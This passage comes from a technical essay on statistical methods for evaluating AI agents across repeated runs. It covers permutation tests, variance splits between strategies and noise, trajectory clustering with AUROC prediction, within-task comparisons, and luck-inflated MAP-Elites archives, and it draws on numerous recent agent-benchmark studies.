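If 20 runs are sorted at random into five groups, the groups explain an average of 21% of the variance in the runs' scores. If ten of the 20 runs passed and each group has four runs, the share is 40% or higher in 15% of random assignments. With ten groups in ten runs, every run is its own group and the share is always 100%. An evaluator who counts every difference of wording as a new strategy will end up with one group per run, because long runs almost never have identical text.

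Groups of one distort other statistics as well. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses two methods to extract "cruxes" from a model, clusters them, and counts the clusters that contain cruxes from both methods. A cluster of one cannot contain both, so the raw overlap depends partly on cluster sizes. The paper therefore keeps the clusters fixed, shuffles the labels that show which method produced each crux, and compares the real overlap with the shuffled overlap.

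The same idea, called a permutation test, works for strategies:

1. Calculate the between-strategy share for the real data.
2. Leave each run's strategy label in place and shuffle the scores among the runs.
3. Calculate the share again, and repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
4. Count the shuffles whose share is at least as large as the real one. Add 1 to this count and to the number of shuffles, then divide the first by the second to get the p-value.

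Adding 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. As *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) points out, it also means that a test with 5,000 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/5,001, or about 0.0002.

Suppose an agent uses two strategies ten times each, and one passes eight times and the other twice. Differences between the strategies account for 36% of the variance in scores, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Of the 184,756 ways to distribute ten passes among twenty runs, 4,252 give a share at least as large, so p is 0.023. This is better evidence of a real difference than a 40% share from five groups of four runs, where p is 0.15.

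The evaluator can also correct the share itself to (share − c)/(1 − c), where c is the chance expectation. In the earlier example of 50 coding runs, the six filled cells of the grid account for 45% of the variance in scores. The chance expectation is 10%, so the corrected share is 39%.

When the data cover several tasks, scores should be shuffled only among runs of the same task. Suppose the agent runs each of the two Django tasks from the earlier example ten times, always using one strategy on the first task and another on the second, and passes nine runs of one task and one of the other. Shuffling all twenty scores together gives a share of 64% and a p-value of about 0.001, as if the strategy mattered a great deal. Shuffling within each task leaves the share unchanged, because each task has only one strategy, so p is 1.

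*Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) restricts its shuffles in this way. It uses every possible arrangement when there are few enough, and otherwise draws 100,000 at random. It shuffles whole trials rather than single turns, because the turns within a trial depend on one another. For the same reason, an agent's run of 100 steps counts as one observation.

A real difference should also recur in new runs, much as a stable habit gives similar averages in two halves of the data. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) applies this reasoning to simulated cars driven by language models. The same drivers should be fast in every run if each has its own style, but their order should change between runs if every decision is a fresh random draw. In most runs, single decisions varied about two to five times as much as the drivers' averages did, and the paper concludes that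 random sampling was the main source of variation.

### What counts as noise depends on the groups

Researchers use the law of total variance with many kinds of group, and treat the variation within groups as noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) groups answers by question and calls the variation between repeated answers prediction noise. *The Resolution Hypothesis* studies methods that improve an agent automatically, and groups scores by the prompt, memory or harness that each attempt produced. Variation within a group is evaluation noise, while variation between groups reflects real differences in the quality of those prompts, memories or harnesses. The same set of scores can therefore give several correct figures for noise, depending on how the scores are grouped.

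Milletarì and Kundu's November 2026 framework has three levels. A scenario is a setting, such as a retail business, with its own tools. An instance is one task in that setting, and a sample is one run of that task. Each task has its own success probability, and each run succeeds independently with that probability.

A simulation illustrates the framework with 20 tasks, whose success probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and 20 runs of each. The average score is 0.4825. Treating the 400 runs as independent evidence about tasks in general gives a standard error of 0.025. Grouping the runs by task gives 0.073, almost three times as much.

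For probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the average variance within tasks is 1/6. Two-thirds of the variance in single-run scores is therefore within tasks. Milletarì and Kundu call this part execution noise, but it may include differences between strategies. If ρ is the success probability on one task, and w_s and p_s now refer to that task alone, the same law gives

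$$\rho(1-\rho) = \sum_s w_s\,p_s(1-p_s) + \sum_s w_s\,(p_s-\rho)^2$$

The framework does not make this second split because it has no strategy labels. Strategies would fit naturally, though, as a level between tasks and runs.

Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27B before and after further training on about 500 tasks in five business scenarios. The average pass rate rose in every scenario, for example from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support, but pass@20, the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts, hardly changed. They conclude that training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve. Without behaviour records, they can't tell whether the model chose good strategies more often or carried them out better.

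### Runs that made no genuine attempt

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) groups runs by the agent's configuration. The agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. The researchers varied five settings, including how much information the agent received, how long it could work and which language model it used. They ran all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks, for 8,640 runs in total.

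Some runs ended with a score no better than a trivial answer would get, or far worse. A few such runs can dominate the variance, because variance depends on squared distances from the mean. Suppose 95% of runs score about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 5% score −1.2. The gap between the two groups accounts for 95% of the total variance.

Wiedmann and colleagues therefore use a hurdle decomposition. They first check whether each completed run beat the trivial score by a set margin, then measure the variation among the runs that did, which they call genuine attempts. For redshift, where a perfect score is 1, a run had to score above 0.25. The last two columns of the table give the ICC, which here is the share of variance that lies between configurations.

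| Task | Completed runs that failed the hurdle | ICC, all completed runs | ICC, runs that cleared the hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy redshift | 53.8% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| Astronomy questions | 4.7% | 29.4% | 6.9% |
| DNA promoters | 0.5% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| RNA folding | 8.7% | 45.7% | 35.2% |
| Pooled, without astronomy questions | 20.6% | 39.4% | 46.1% |

Excluding runs that were not genuine attempts lowers run-to-run noise from about 61% to 54% of the variance in the pooled data. On RNA folding and the astronomy questions, however, the exclusion raises the noise share. One reason is that the configuration also affects whether a run is a genuine attempt, so excluding failures removes part of the configuration's effect along with the noise. On the redshift task, no run failed when the agent had a full recipe, while about 90% failed when it had only the task description. Wiedmann and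 colleagues warn that selecting runs by outcome can bias the estimate, and they report estimates with and without the exclusion.

The term "genuine attempt" is also misleading, because it describes behaviour but is defined entirely by the score. In 99.3% of the redshift runs, the agent successfully executed at least one command involving the right specialist model, so the same must be true of at least 98% of the runs that failed the hurdle. Most of those agents seem to have tried the task and done it badly.

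*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses logs to exclude runs in which the credit ran out, the agent's sandbox failed or the agent made no tool calls, and then measures how much the remaining scores vary. This comes closer to separating broken runs from poor ones, but the last criterion can also exclude working runs, since an agent that answers from memory makes no tool calls.

The 54%, like the execution noise of Milletarì and Kundu, may include differences in strategy, because two runs with the same configuration can take different approaches. Wiedmann and colleagues had a judge model describe every run and sorted the descriptions into categories of behaviour. In principle, those categories could serve as strategies in a further split, but they may contain outcome leakage because the judge received facts about the scoring along with the log.

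Instructions to check the answer had the smallest effect on scores of the five settings, and the categories help to explain why. The agents hardly changed what they did. Even the strictest instruction raised the share of runs that checked against reference data only from 19% to 22%, so the small effect does not show that checking is of little use. When the agents instead had a tool that scored their current answer, that share roughly tripled and scores rose on every task.

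### An insight in two runs out of four

Sometimes almost all the noise in an average score comes from differences in strategy between runs. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 hours and eight processors to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. To see how much the results vary, they ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on six of the benchmarks, measuring each result as a percentage improvement over the published model.

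| Benchmark | Four runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DART-Eval | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4, 6.2 | 6.1 | 0.3 |
| TIDMAD | 7.4, 7.7, 7.1, 7.8 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| CheMixHub | 11.9, 12.4, 10.7, 11.3 | 11.6 | 0.7 |
| Mars-Bench | 46.4, 45.1, 47.6, 44.3 | 45.9 | 1.5 |
| PFDelta | 64.4, 65.3, 32.5, 29.4 | 47.9 | 19.6 |

PFDelta concerns the flow of electricity through a power grid, and its metric measures how far a model's predictions violate the physical balance of power. In two of the four runs, the agent thought to build this measure into the model's training objective. Zhong and colleagues attribute the large standard deviation to this insight. On Mars-Bench, by contrast, the agent switched to a stronger image model in every run, which produced a similarly large gain.

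Unlike a list of passes and failures, the PFDelta scores fall into two clumps, with two high runs and two low ones. The difference between the clumps accounts for 99.5% of the variance. This pattern is a good reason to look for two strategies. An evaluator who treated the results as noise would report an average improvement of 47.9%, give or take 19.6, though no run came within 15 points of that average.

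The 99.5% figure is weak evidence by itself. Splitting four runs at random into two pairs would explain 33% of the variance in their scores on average. There are only six ways to choose which two runs have the label, and two of them give the maximum share, so the permutation test can't produce a p-value below 1/3. Someone who already knew the scores might also have looked harder for an insight in the better runs.

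Other evidence makes the explanation convincing. On the other five benchmarks, the standard deviation was at most 1.5 points, while the gap between the two PFDelta groups is about 34. Applying the insight also means training the model on the quantity that the benchmark measures, which would explain the higher scores. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the agent to tuning numerical settings, it improved on the published model by only 4.6%. When they gave it extra instructions for developing research ideas, it made the balance of power its main training objective and reached 91.0%. Checking the finished training code for the insight doesn't require looking at the score, so labelling a few more runs this way would settle whether the insight explains the gap.

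### Identical agents in USACOArena

*Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) infers varied behaviour partly from varied scores. Its USACOArena is a programming contest in which agents spend credits from a fixed budget on tokens, tests and hints. Each match has 12 problems worth a total of 54 points, with more points for harder problems.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether an agent's performance is predictable by having two identical copies of the older model Gemini 2.5 Pro compete in nine matches. The 18 scores varied widely, matches rarely ended in a tie, and spending more credits did not reliably raise the score. They describe this as a striking diversity of behaviour.

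A single strategy could produce the same results. An agent that always attempts the same four problems in the same order, each worth five points, and has an even chance of solving each would score between 0 and 20, with a standard deviation of 5. Two copies of this agent would tie in 27% of matches, so about six or seven matches out of nine would have a winner. The lack of a link between credits and scores doesn't rule out a single strategy, because luck in solving problems would also weaken that link.

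Trajectories can reveal differences in behaviour that scores can't. Zhou and colleagues examined one match in detail and found that one copy of the agent worked methodically upwards from the easier problems, while the other got stuck on difficult ones. So identical agents do sometimes behave differently in the arena, and this difference plausibly explains the result of that match. But one match out of nine can't show how much of the overall spread in scores comes from such differences.

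Zhou and colleagues also propose a general pattern, the "First-Move Effect", in which an agent that solves its first problem goes on to take sensible risks, while one that fails uses up its budget and becomes too cautious. They give no figure for the strength of this link. Solving the first problem also adds points to the final score, so the first result and the final score would be somewhat correlated even if the agent behaved identically afterwards.

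Scores may also affect behaviour. Each agent sees its own score and a leaderboard on every turn, so an agent that falls behind through bad luck may change its strategy. The two competitors in a match are therefore not independent either, which matters for any test of the link between behaviour and score.

The existing logs may be enough for a better test. Someone who can't see the results could record whether each of the 18 copies began with an easy or a hard problem, a choice the agent makes before it has any points. For matches where the two copies began differently, a permutation test would randomly swap the two scores within each match and compare the resulting average advantage of an easy start with the observed one. If the copies began differently in all nine matches, there would be 512 arrangements, enough to detect a strong effect. The researchers already count attempted problems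 and submissions when they compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5-Codex. The same counts for the 18 copies would show how much their behaviour varied, regardless of their scores.

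## How to find where good outcomes cluster

When differences between strategies explain part of the variation in an agent's scores, an evaluator will want to know which strategies do well. This procedure finds out without letting the scores shape the groups:

1. Collect many runs of one agent on each task, and put the scores aside.
2. Group the runs by behaviour, using a rule precise enough to place a new run.
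3. Add the scores and count the passes in each group.
4. Calculate a success rate and a confidence interval for every group within each task.
5. Collect new runs, group them by the same rule, and calculate the rates again from the new runs alone.

For step 4, the textbook interval (the rate plus or minus about two standard errors) is unsuitable for small groups, because it has no width when every run in a group passes. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a group of n runs with an observed success rate of p̂, it is

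$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table applies it to the earlier example of 50 coding runs on one task.

| Files read | Test runs | Passes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | none | 1 of 12 | 8% | 1% to 35% |
| 1–2 | 1–2 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 22% to 78% |
| 3–9 | none | 1 of 4 | 25% | 5% to 70% |
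| 3–9 | 1–2 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 3–9 | 3 or more | 3 of 4 | 75% | 30% to 95% |
| 10 or more | 1–2 | 1 of 2 | 50% | 9% to 91% |

The two largest groups clearly differ. But the data can't show whether running the tests three or more times is worse than running them once or twice, because a group of only four runs is compatible with almost any success rate.

Estimating an agent's success rate takes more runs than estimating its typical behaviour. Gao and colleagues drew separate samples of 25 runs from the same agent and compared how often each kind of action occurred. The median Jensen–Shannon distance between two such samples was 0.060 to 0.069, while the distance between different agents was 0.149 to 0.244. Twenty-five runs were therefore enough to tell these agents apart by their actions, but a success rate of about 50% from 25 runs has a confidence interval 36 percentage points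 wide.

The evaluator also has to decide which part of a run to group. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) gives an example in which an agent decides whether to allow access to a system. Clustering its final answers produced one group of 58 runs, one of 37 and three single runs. The two larger groups correspond to different answers, and the user picked one as the desirable outcome. These clusters are useful for sorting runs by result, but they cannot show which behaviour leads to a good result. The three single runs had to be set aside because a group of one can only have a success rate of 0% or 100%.

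*Behavior Graphs* (2026) describes a method that instead groups what happens during a robot's run. It divides each run into short windows of time, clusters the windows from all runs by what the robot perceived and did, and merges neighbouring windows that fall in the same cluster. This produces a single diagram of the paths from a starting point to success or failure. Arrows show how often the robots went from one kind of behaviour to the next, and colours show how likely success was from each.

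### Fifty runs of each task

*Divergent Paths* applies a similar method to language-model agents. The researchers used three benchmarks: τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench; BFCLv3, a version of the function-calling benchmark with several turns per task; and AgentClinic, which simulates medical consultations. They ran three older models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini, 50 times each on every task they selected.

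An embedding model converted each of the agent's actions, and each response from the environment, into a list of 3,072 numbers. For each task, the researchers joined every action to its response and pooled these steps from all the runs. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then identified dense regions of similar steps. It doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance, and it leaves isolated steps unassigned. The algorithm clustered individual steps, so a run is a path from cluster to cluster.

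The researchers added the outcomes only after the algorithm had formed the clusters, colouring each cluster by the share of its runs that had succeeded, from red for none to green for all. Their diagram of 100 runs of one retail task shows successful and failed runs gradually separating. The diagram is easy to read but has no confidence intervals, and a cluster with only a few runs may be bright green by chance.

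Better evidence comes from predicting the results of runs that played no part in fitting the predictor. The researchers divided each task's runs into three parts, fitted simple classifiers to two parts (about 33 runs) and tested them on the third, then rotated the parts. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. If s_i are the scores of the n₁ successes and s_j those of the n₀ failures,

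$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i,j}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\right)$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. If three successes receive scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures receive 0.6 and 0.2, the success has the higher score in five of the six success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

The table gives the best result for each kind of input. "Averaged steps" means that the classifier received only the average of a run's embeddings, and "clusters" means that it received the sequence of clusters the run passed through.

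| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Averaged steps | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| τ²-Bench, Qwen3-Next-80B | 38 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5-mini | 41 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| BFCLv3, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| BFCLv3, Qwen3-Next-80B | 40 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| BFCLv3, GPT-5-mini | 20 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| AgentClinic, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
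| AgentClinic, Qwen3-Next-80B | 13 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| AgentClinic, GPT-5-mini | 13 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The better of the two inputs gives an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.95 in every row. These figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the best of several classifiers, chosen after the test, but even the lowest is well above chance. Successful and failed runs of the same task usually differ in what the agent does and what it gets back.

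The order of the steps added little. In most rows, a classifier given only how often a run visited each cluster did about as well as one that also used short sequences of clusters. The main exception was GPT-5-mini on BFCLv3, where using pairs of consecutive clusters raised the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.95. With only 33 runs to learn from, a classifier may miss longer patterns that matter.

Including the agent's reasoning in the clusters did not help either; it lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.85. The researchers tested this only on τ²-Bench and only with Qwen3-Next-80B, the one model whose reasoning was visible.

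### Which tasks and steps to leave out

The researchers dropped every task on which all runs passed or all runs failed. If every run has the same result, no group can do better than another, and AUROC has no pairs of passing and failing runs to compare. They screened tasks from two benchmarks with ten runs of Qwen3-Next-80B, keeping 200 of 278 from τ²-Bench and 200 of 400 from BFCLv3. For AgentClinic, they ran all 214 consultations 50 times with each model and filtered them afterwards.

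This narrows the scope of the results. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row, so a ten-run screen removes many tasks with occasional failures. The AUROC figures apply to tasks whose outcome was in real doubt and don't measure how well the method would find a dependable agent's rare failures.

In AgentClinic, the last step is the diagnosis, which is also what the grader marks, so the researchers removed that step before clustering. Otherwise, successful runs might have clustered together only because they gave the right answer. The researchers also found that the models could often reach the diagnosis from medical knowledge alone, so they kept only consultations in which success fell clearly when the agent could not order tests. That left 26 of 150 mixed-outcome consultations for GPT-5-mini.

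Even so, AgentClinic had the lowest scores, partly because the final diagnosis involves some chance, as the earlier experiment with repeated diagnoses showed. For the three models in the table, this chance limits any predictor based on the earlier steps to an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. The limit for GPT-5.6-Terra, a newer model, was 0.99 because its diagnosis hardly ever changed from right to wrong.

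The other two benchmarks may have a milder form of the same leakage. A τ²-Bench run succeeds if the agent makes the right changes to a database, and the log records those changes as actions and responses. A green cluster late in a run may therefore contain the correct refund itself rather than a way of working that led to it. But predictions from unfinished runs show that at least some of the signal appears before the end. One version of the predictor stopped a run only when it was at least 90% confident. It stopped 45% of τ²-Bench runs early and correctly predicted the outcome of 84% of those. On BFCLv3, it stopped 37% early and was correct for 90% of those.

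### A predictor is not an explanation

The researchers also built Precog-RM, a model that learns from many tasks how to tell successful runs from failed ones. Given one successful and one failed run of a new task, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 on τ²-Bench, compared with 0.75 for the best simple classifier. It did worse on benchmarks it wasn't trained on, where it was no better than the same network with random weights.

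Precog-RM is useful for prediction but unsuitable for mapping agents' strategies. It learns to place runs close together when they have similar outcomes, so its groups would differ in success rate by construction.

Even when runs are clustered without using their outcomes, a cluster can predict success without causing it. Comparing runs of the same task removes the effect of task difficulty, but the environment can still vary between runs. In τ²-Bench, a vague reply from the simulated customer may both send the agent down an unusual path and make the task harder to complete. Averaged embeddings of only the agent's actions and of only the environment's responses predicted success almost equally well. The clusters combine both, so a red cluster might reflect a bad decision by the agent or an unhelpful customer.

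To find out whether a strategy causes success, an evaluator has to change the agent's behaviour and see whether the results change. One way is to tell the agent to follow the strategy in a random half of new runs. Comparing the two halves would measure the effect of the instruction, which might also change other behaviour, but differences between customers would even out across the halves.

Prediction alone is enough for some purposes. While training a small model, the researchers used Precog-RM to end runs early once the result seemed clear. In one set-up, this cut computation by 47.3%. The trained model passed 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training and 20.8% before any training.

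### Comparing strategies within each task

Combining runs from different tasks can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example of an agent that sometimes reads the code before editing and sometimes edits straight away.

| Task | Reads first | Edits first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 of 4 (100%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Hard | 4 of 16 (25%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Both together | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

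Reading first has the higher success rate on each task but looks much worse overall, because the agent mostly reads first when the task is hard. The remedy is to calculate the difference within each task and then average the differences. If n_At and n_Bt are the numbers of runs that used strategies A and B on task t, a common choice is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(\hat p_{At} - \hat p_{Bt})}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{n_{At}\,n_{Bt}}{n_{At} + n_{Bt}}$$

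Both tasks here have a weight of 3.2, so reading first is ahead by about 19 points. A task where the agent always used the same strategy has a weight of zero because it offers no comparison.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three coding agents on two versions of SWE-bench. Failed runs were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. This suggested that evaluators could use length to spot runs that were likely to fail, but the comparison combined tasks of different difficulty, which may explain some of the gap.

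*Beyond Resolution Rates*, which found the reversal mentioned earlier, used 9,374 runs from 19 agents that each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But when runs on the same task were compared, the successful ones tended to be longer. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 63% of those tasks.

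Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a strong agent takes 40 steps on an easy task and 60 on a hard one, and solves both. A weak agent takes 30 and 50 steps, and solves only the easy task. The weak agent's failure is longer than its success, but on the hard task the successful run is longer than the failed one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a longer run, because the first is between different tasks and the second is between different agents. Comparing successes and failures across fifty runs of one agent on one task holds both fixed, which the study could not do with one run per agent and task.

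### Reading before editing

How an agent begins is a more consistent guide to its success than how long it runs. Across the 19 agents in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, those that made their first edit later, on average, tended to have higher success rates (rank correlation 0.68). Success rates tended to be lower for agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing (−0.78) and higher for agents that spent more of the whole run testing (0.50). The agents behaved much the same way whether the required fix was small or large.

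All the agents attempted essentially the same tasks, so differences in difficulty can't explain these correlations, but differences between the models might. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 first edited the code at step 9.4 on average, while one using the much older Claude 3 Opus edited immediately. The newer model is also better at many other things, so making the older one wait might not help it much. The correlation with testing also has an exception, since one agent solved 78% of tasks with almost no testing.

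Comparing runs within each agent is closer to what a developer needs. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) analysed 64,380 SWE-bench runs from 126 configurations, each pairing a model with one of 43 harnesses, and measured the link between a behaviour and success separately for each configuration. Only 40 configurations varied enough in exploring the code before the first edit for that link to be measured. Exploring first went with success in 26 of them and with failure in 12, but the average effect was weak, at 0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1.

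Case studies by Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest why the link is positive but modest. On one Django task, an agent called Prometheus studied the repository's existing patterns and made a small fix, while two other agents misjudged the problem and tried complicated fixes. On another task, Prometheus correctly worked out what was wrong but kept gathering information until it reached a limit, and never wrote a patch.

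### The same sign in different harnesses

Other signals were associated with success in some configurations and failure in others. Ma and colleagues found that runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed in 47 configurations and less likely to succeed in 48. Running a test after an edit was associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33.

An even split is also what chance would produce if errors had nothing to do with success in any configuration. To check this, Ma and colleagues used I², a statistic from medical meta-analysis. If K configurations have estimated effects V_m, sampling variances σ_m² and a weighted average effect of V̄, then

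$$Q = \sum_m \frac{(V_m - \bar V)^2}{\sigma_m^2}, \qquad I^2 = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{K-1}{Q}\right)$$

Q is about K − 1 when the effects differ only by sampling noise. For the error rate, I² was 69.4%, which means that Q was more than three times K − 1, so at least some of the differences between configurations are real.

Ma and colleagues suggest that errors mean different things in different workflows. A series of errors may mean that the agent is lost if the harness encourages long exploration, or that it is repairing its work if the harness is built around quick edits and tests. This is plausible, but the data do not establish that the harness is responsible. Differences between harnesses explained 35.5% of the variation in the effect of errors, but randomly shuffled harness labels explained 33% on average across the study's continuous features, because there are so many harnesses.

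The evidence about the harness is much better for run length. The harness explained 64% of the variation in the link between run length and success, and model family explained 10%. Shuffled labels rarely explained more than 45%. However, the link varied mostly in strength, not direction, and shorter runs went with success in 93 of 103 configurations. This agrees with the agent-by-agent result in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, but neither comparison adjusts for task difficulty.

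A developer who moves an agent to a new harness should therefore measure the success rates of its strategies again. A rule such as "stop the run after three errors" could save money in one harness and end promising runs in another.

### Perfect groups that are only lucky

Holding the task, the model and the harness fixed leaves fewer runs in each group, and small groups often look better or worse than they are. Suppose an evaluator sorts 100 runs into 20 groups of five, and every group has a true success rate of 50%. The chance that all five runs in a given group pass is 1/32. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 20 groups is

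$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{32}\right)^{20} \approx 0.47$$

An evaluator would therefore have a 47% chance of seeing at least one group pass every run, even when no strategy is better than any other. The chance that at least one group passes every run or fails every run is 72%. The best of the 20 groups has an observed success rate that averages 89%, but new runs of that group would pass only half the time.

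Confidence intervals for single groups do not prevent this mistake. The Wilson interval for five passes out of five is 57% to 100%, which excludes the true rate. About one in 20 95% intervals should miss the true rate, so about one miss is expected among 20 groups. Dividing the permitted 5% error rate among the groups corrects for this. It raises z from 1.96 to 3.02 and widens the interval to 35% to 100%. The permutation test described earlier also works if the evaluator records the success rate of the best group after each shuffle, because the shuffled data then have as many chances to produce a lucky group as the real data had.

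Using fewer, larger groups helps a great deal. If the same 100 runs form ten groups of ten, the chance of at least one perfect group falls to 1%. However, a larger group may combine a good strategy with a bad one.

New runs provide the most direct check. If a group's true success rate is 50%, there is only a 1% chance that at least nine of ten new runs in that group will pass. If it is 90%, the chance is 74%. The evaluator must assign the new runs to groups using the original rule, since clustering all the runs again might produce different groups. Rare strategies take more runs to check. If a group contains 5% of the runs, getting ten more examples takes about 200 new runs.

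### Lucky entries in quality-diversity archives

Researchers who use MAP-Elites have met the same problem, because the standard method tests each design only once before it competes for a cell. One test is enough only if it always gives the same result. A simulated robot may start each test in a slightly different position, so a poor design may walk well once by chance.

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, describe how the collection, which they call an archive, then fills with designs that scored well by luck. The problem is worse in a search than in a single analysis because a search tests so many candidates. Suppose 100 candidates for one cell each have a true success rate of 50%, and the program tests each on five trials. At least one will score 100% in 96% of searches. A better candidate, with a true rate of 90%, cannot replace that one if it passes only four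 of its five trials.

Luck can also affect which cell of the archive a design lands in. Flageat and Cully treat both the fitness and the behaviour descriptor as distributions instead of fixed values. A design whose behaviour varies greatly from test to test can land in several cells, including some that its behaviour rarely matches, so the archive may look more varied than it is.

Their remedy for measuring an archive is to re-evaluate it:

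1. Test the design in each cell many more times. Flageat and Cully used 512 tests, where earlier studies had used 50.
2. Take the median fitness and the median descriptor from those tests.
3. Place each design in a new, empty grid according to the medians, keeping the better one if two designs belong in the same cell.

The new grid is the corrected archive. Its coverage and QD-score describe what the designs do reliably. The QD-score loss is the share of the original QD-score that disappears. If the earlier grid of instructions for a coding agent had a corrected QD-score of 2.6 instead of 3.9, the loss would be 33%. (For an agent that simply passes or fails, the mean is a better choice than the median, which would turn a success rate of 60% into 1.)

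Flageat and Cully compared seven methods on four simulated robot tasks. Standard MAP-Elites had the largest QD-score loss. On a walking task, it had a lower corrected QD-score than a method that only generated random designs and kept the best in each cell. MAP-Elites kept making small changes to existing designs until one got a lucky test result, while the random method gave each type of design fewer chances to get one.

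Testing every new design several times used up the budget and discarded unreliable early designs that could have led to good ones. Two other approaches did better. One, Deep-Grid, keeps several designs in each cell and lets new designs replace old ones even if the new ones score lower, so a design that scored well by luck does not stay forever. It was the best method on three of the four tasks. The other approach retests the whole archive each round and updates the averages. Methods of this kind were best on the hardest task, a four-legged robot moving in three dimensions.

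*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) calls an uncorrected archive "illusory". Its method, ARIA, tries to improve the designs as well as measure them. It makes small changes to a design, selecting first for those that keep its behaviour in the intended cell, then for those that raise its fitness. It also starts from designs in filled cells to reach empty neighbouring cells.

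An evaluator mapping an agent's strategies can use the same approach, but may not be able to retest each strategy directly. A researcher can retest a robot design because it is a fixed program. A group of agent runs only records what the agent did, and the agent may choose a different strategy next time. If each cell contains a different set of instructions, the evaluator can rerun each set and build a corrected archive. If the cells only describe runs made under the same instructions, the evaluator needs a new sample of runs from the whole agent.

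### One winning style or several

After checking that the groups are real, an evaluator can ask whether good results come from one kind of behaviour or several. *MINDGAMES* (2026) offers a comparison between games, using data from a competition in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents to play four games against one another. For the final round of the small-model division, the organisers converted each agent's responses in a game to embeddings, averaged them and measured how similar the agents' averages were. They measured each agent's strength with TrueSkill, a rating based on which agents it beat and lost to.

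In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields, and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. The three strongest agents, with ratings of 36.8, 31.8 and 29.8, gave very similar responses. The responses of weaker agents, such as those rated 17.4 and 5.5, were much less like theirs. *MINDGAMES* interprets this as a sign that winning strategies occupy a narrow region of possible behaviour.

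The results were different in Secret Mafia, a game in which six players have hidden roles and the majority tries to identify the mafia through discussion and votes. The four best agents formed two groups. One agent, rated 23.8, responded differently from the other three, which were rated 27.2, 18.4 and 12.5, so more than one style seemed to work.

The evidence is stronger for Colonel Blotto than for Secret Mafia. In 446 games, no error by the top three Blotto agents ended a game, so their ratings mostly reflect how well they played. In Secret Mafia, the top agent made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129, and 61 games ended because an opponent forfeited. An agent could therefore earn a high rating by making valid moves while others failed. The two groups may be two ways of playing well, or they may differ only in how they wrote messages, with little effect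 on the result.

Averaging also hides variety within an agent. If one agent alternates between two ways of dividing its troops, its average response lies between them and may describe neither. Some of the apparent difference between the games also comes from the response format, because every Blotto move is a short list of numbers, while Secret Mafia allows free conversation. A better comparison would embed individual games, group them without using the results, and then compare the groups' success rates. *MINDGAMES* provides a fixed set of opponents that make few fatal errors, so new games against them could test whether both Secret Mafia styles still win when opponents rarely forfeit.

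## Whether varied behaviour goes with success or failure

An agent that handles one task in several ways may be struggling with it, or may know several good ways of doing it. Studies that only observe agents mostly find that consistent behaviour accompanies success. Experiments that change how much an agent's behaviour varies have had mixed results, and in some of them variety helped.

### Consistent behaviour and correct answers

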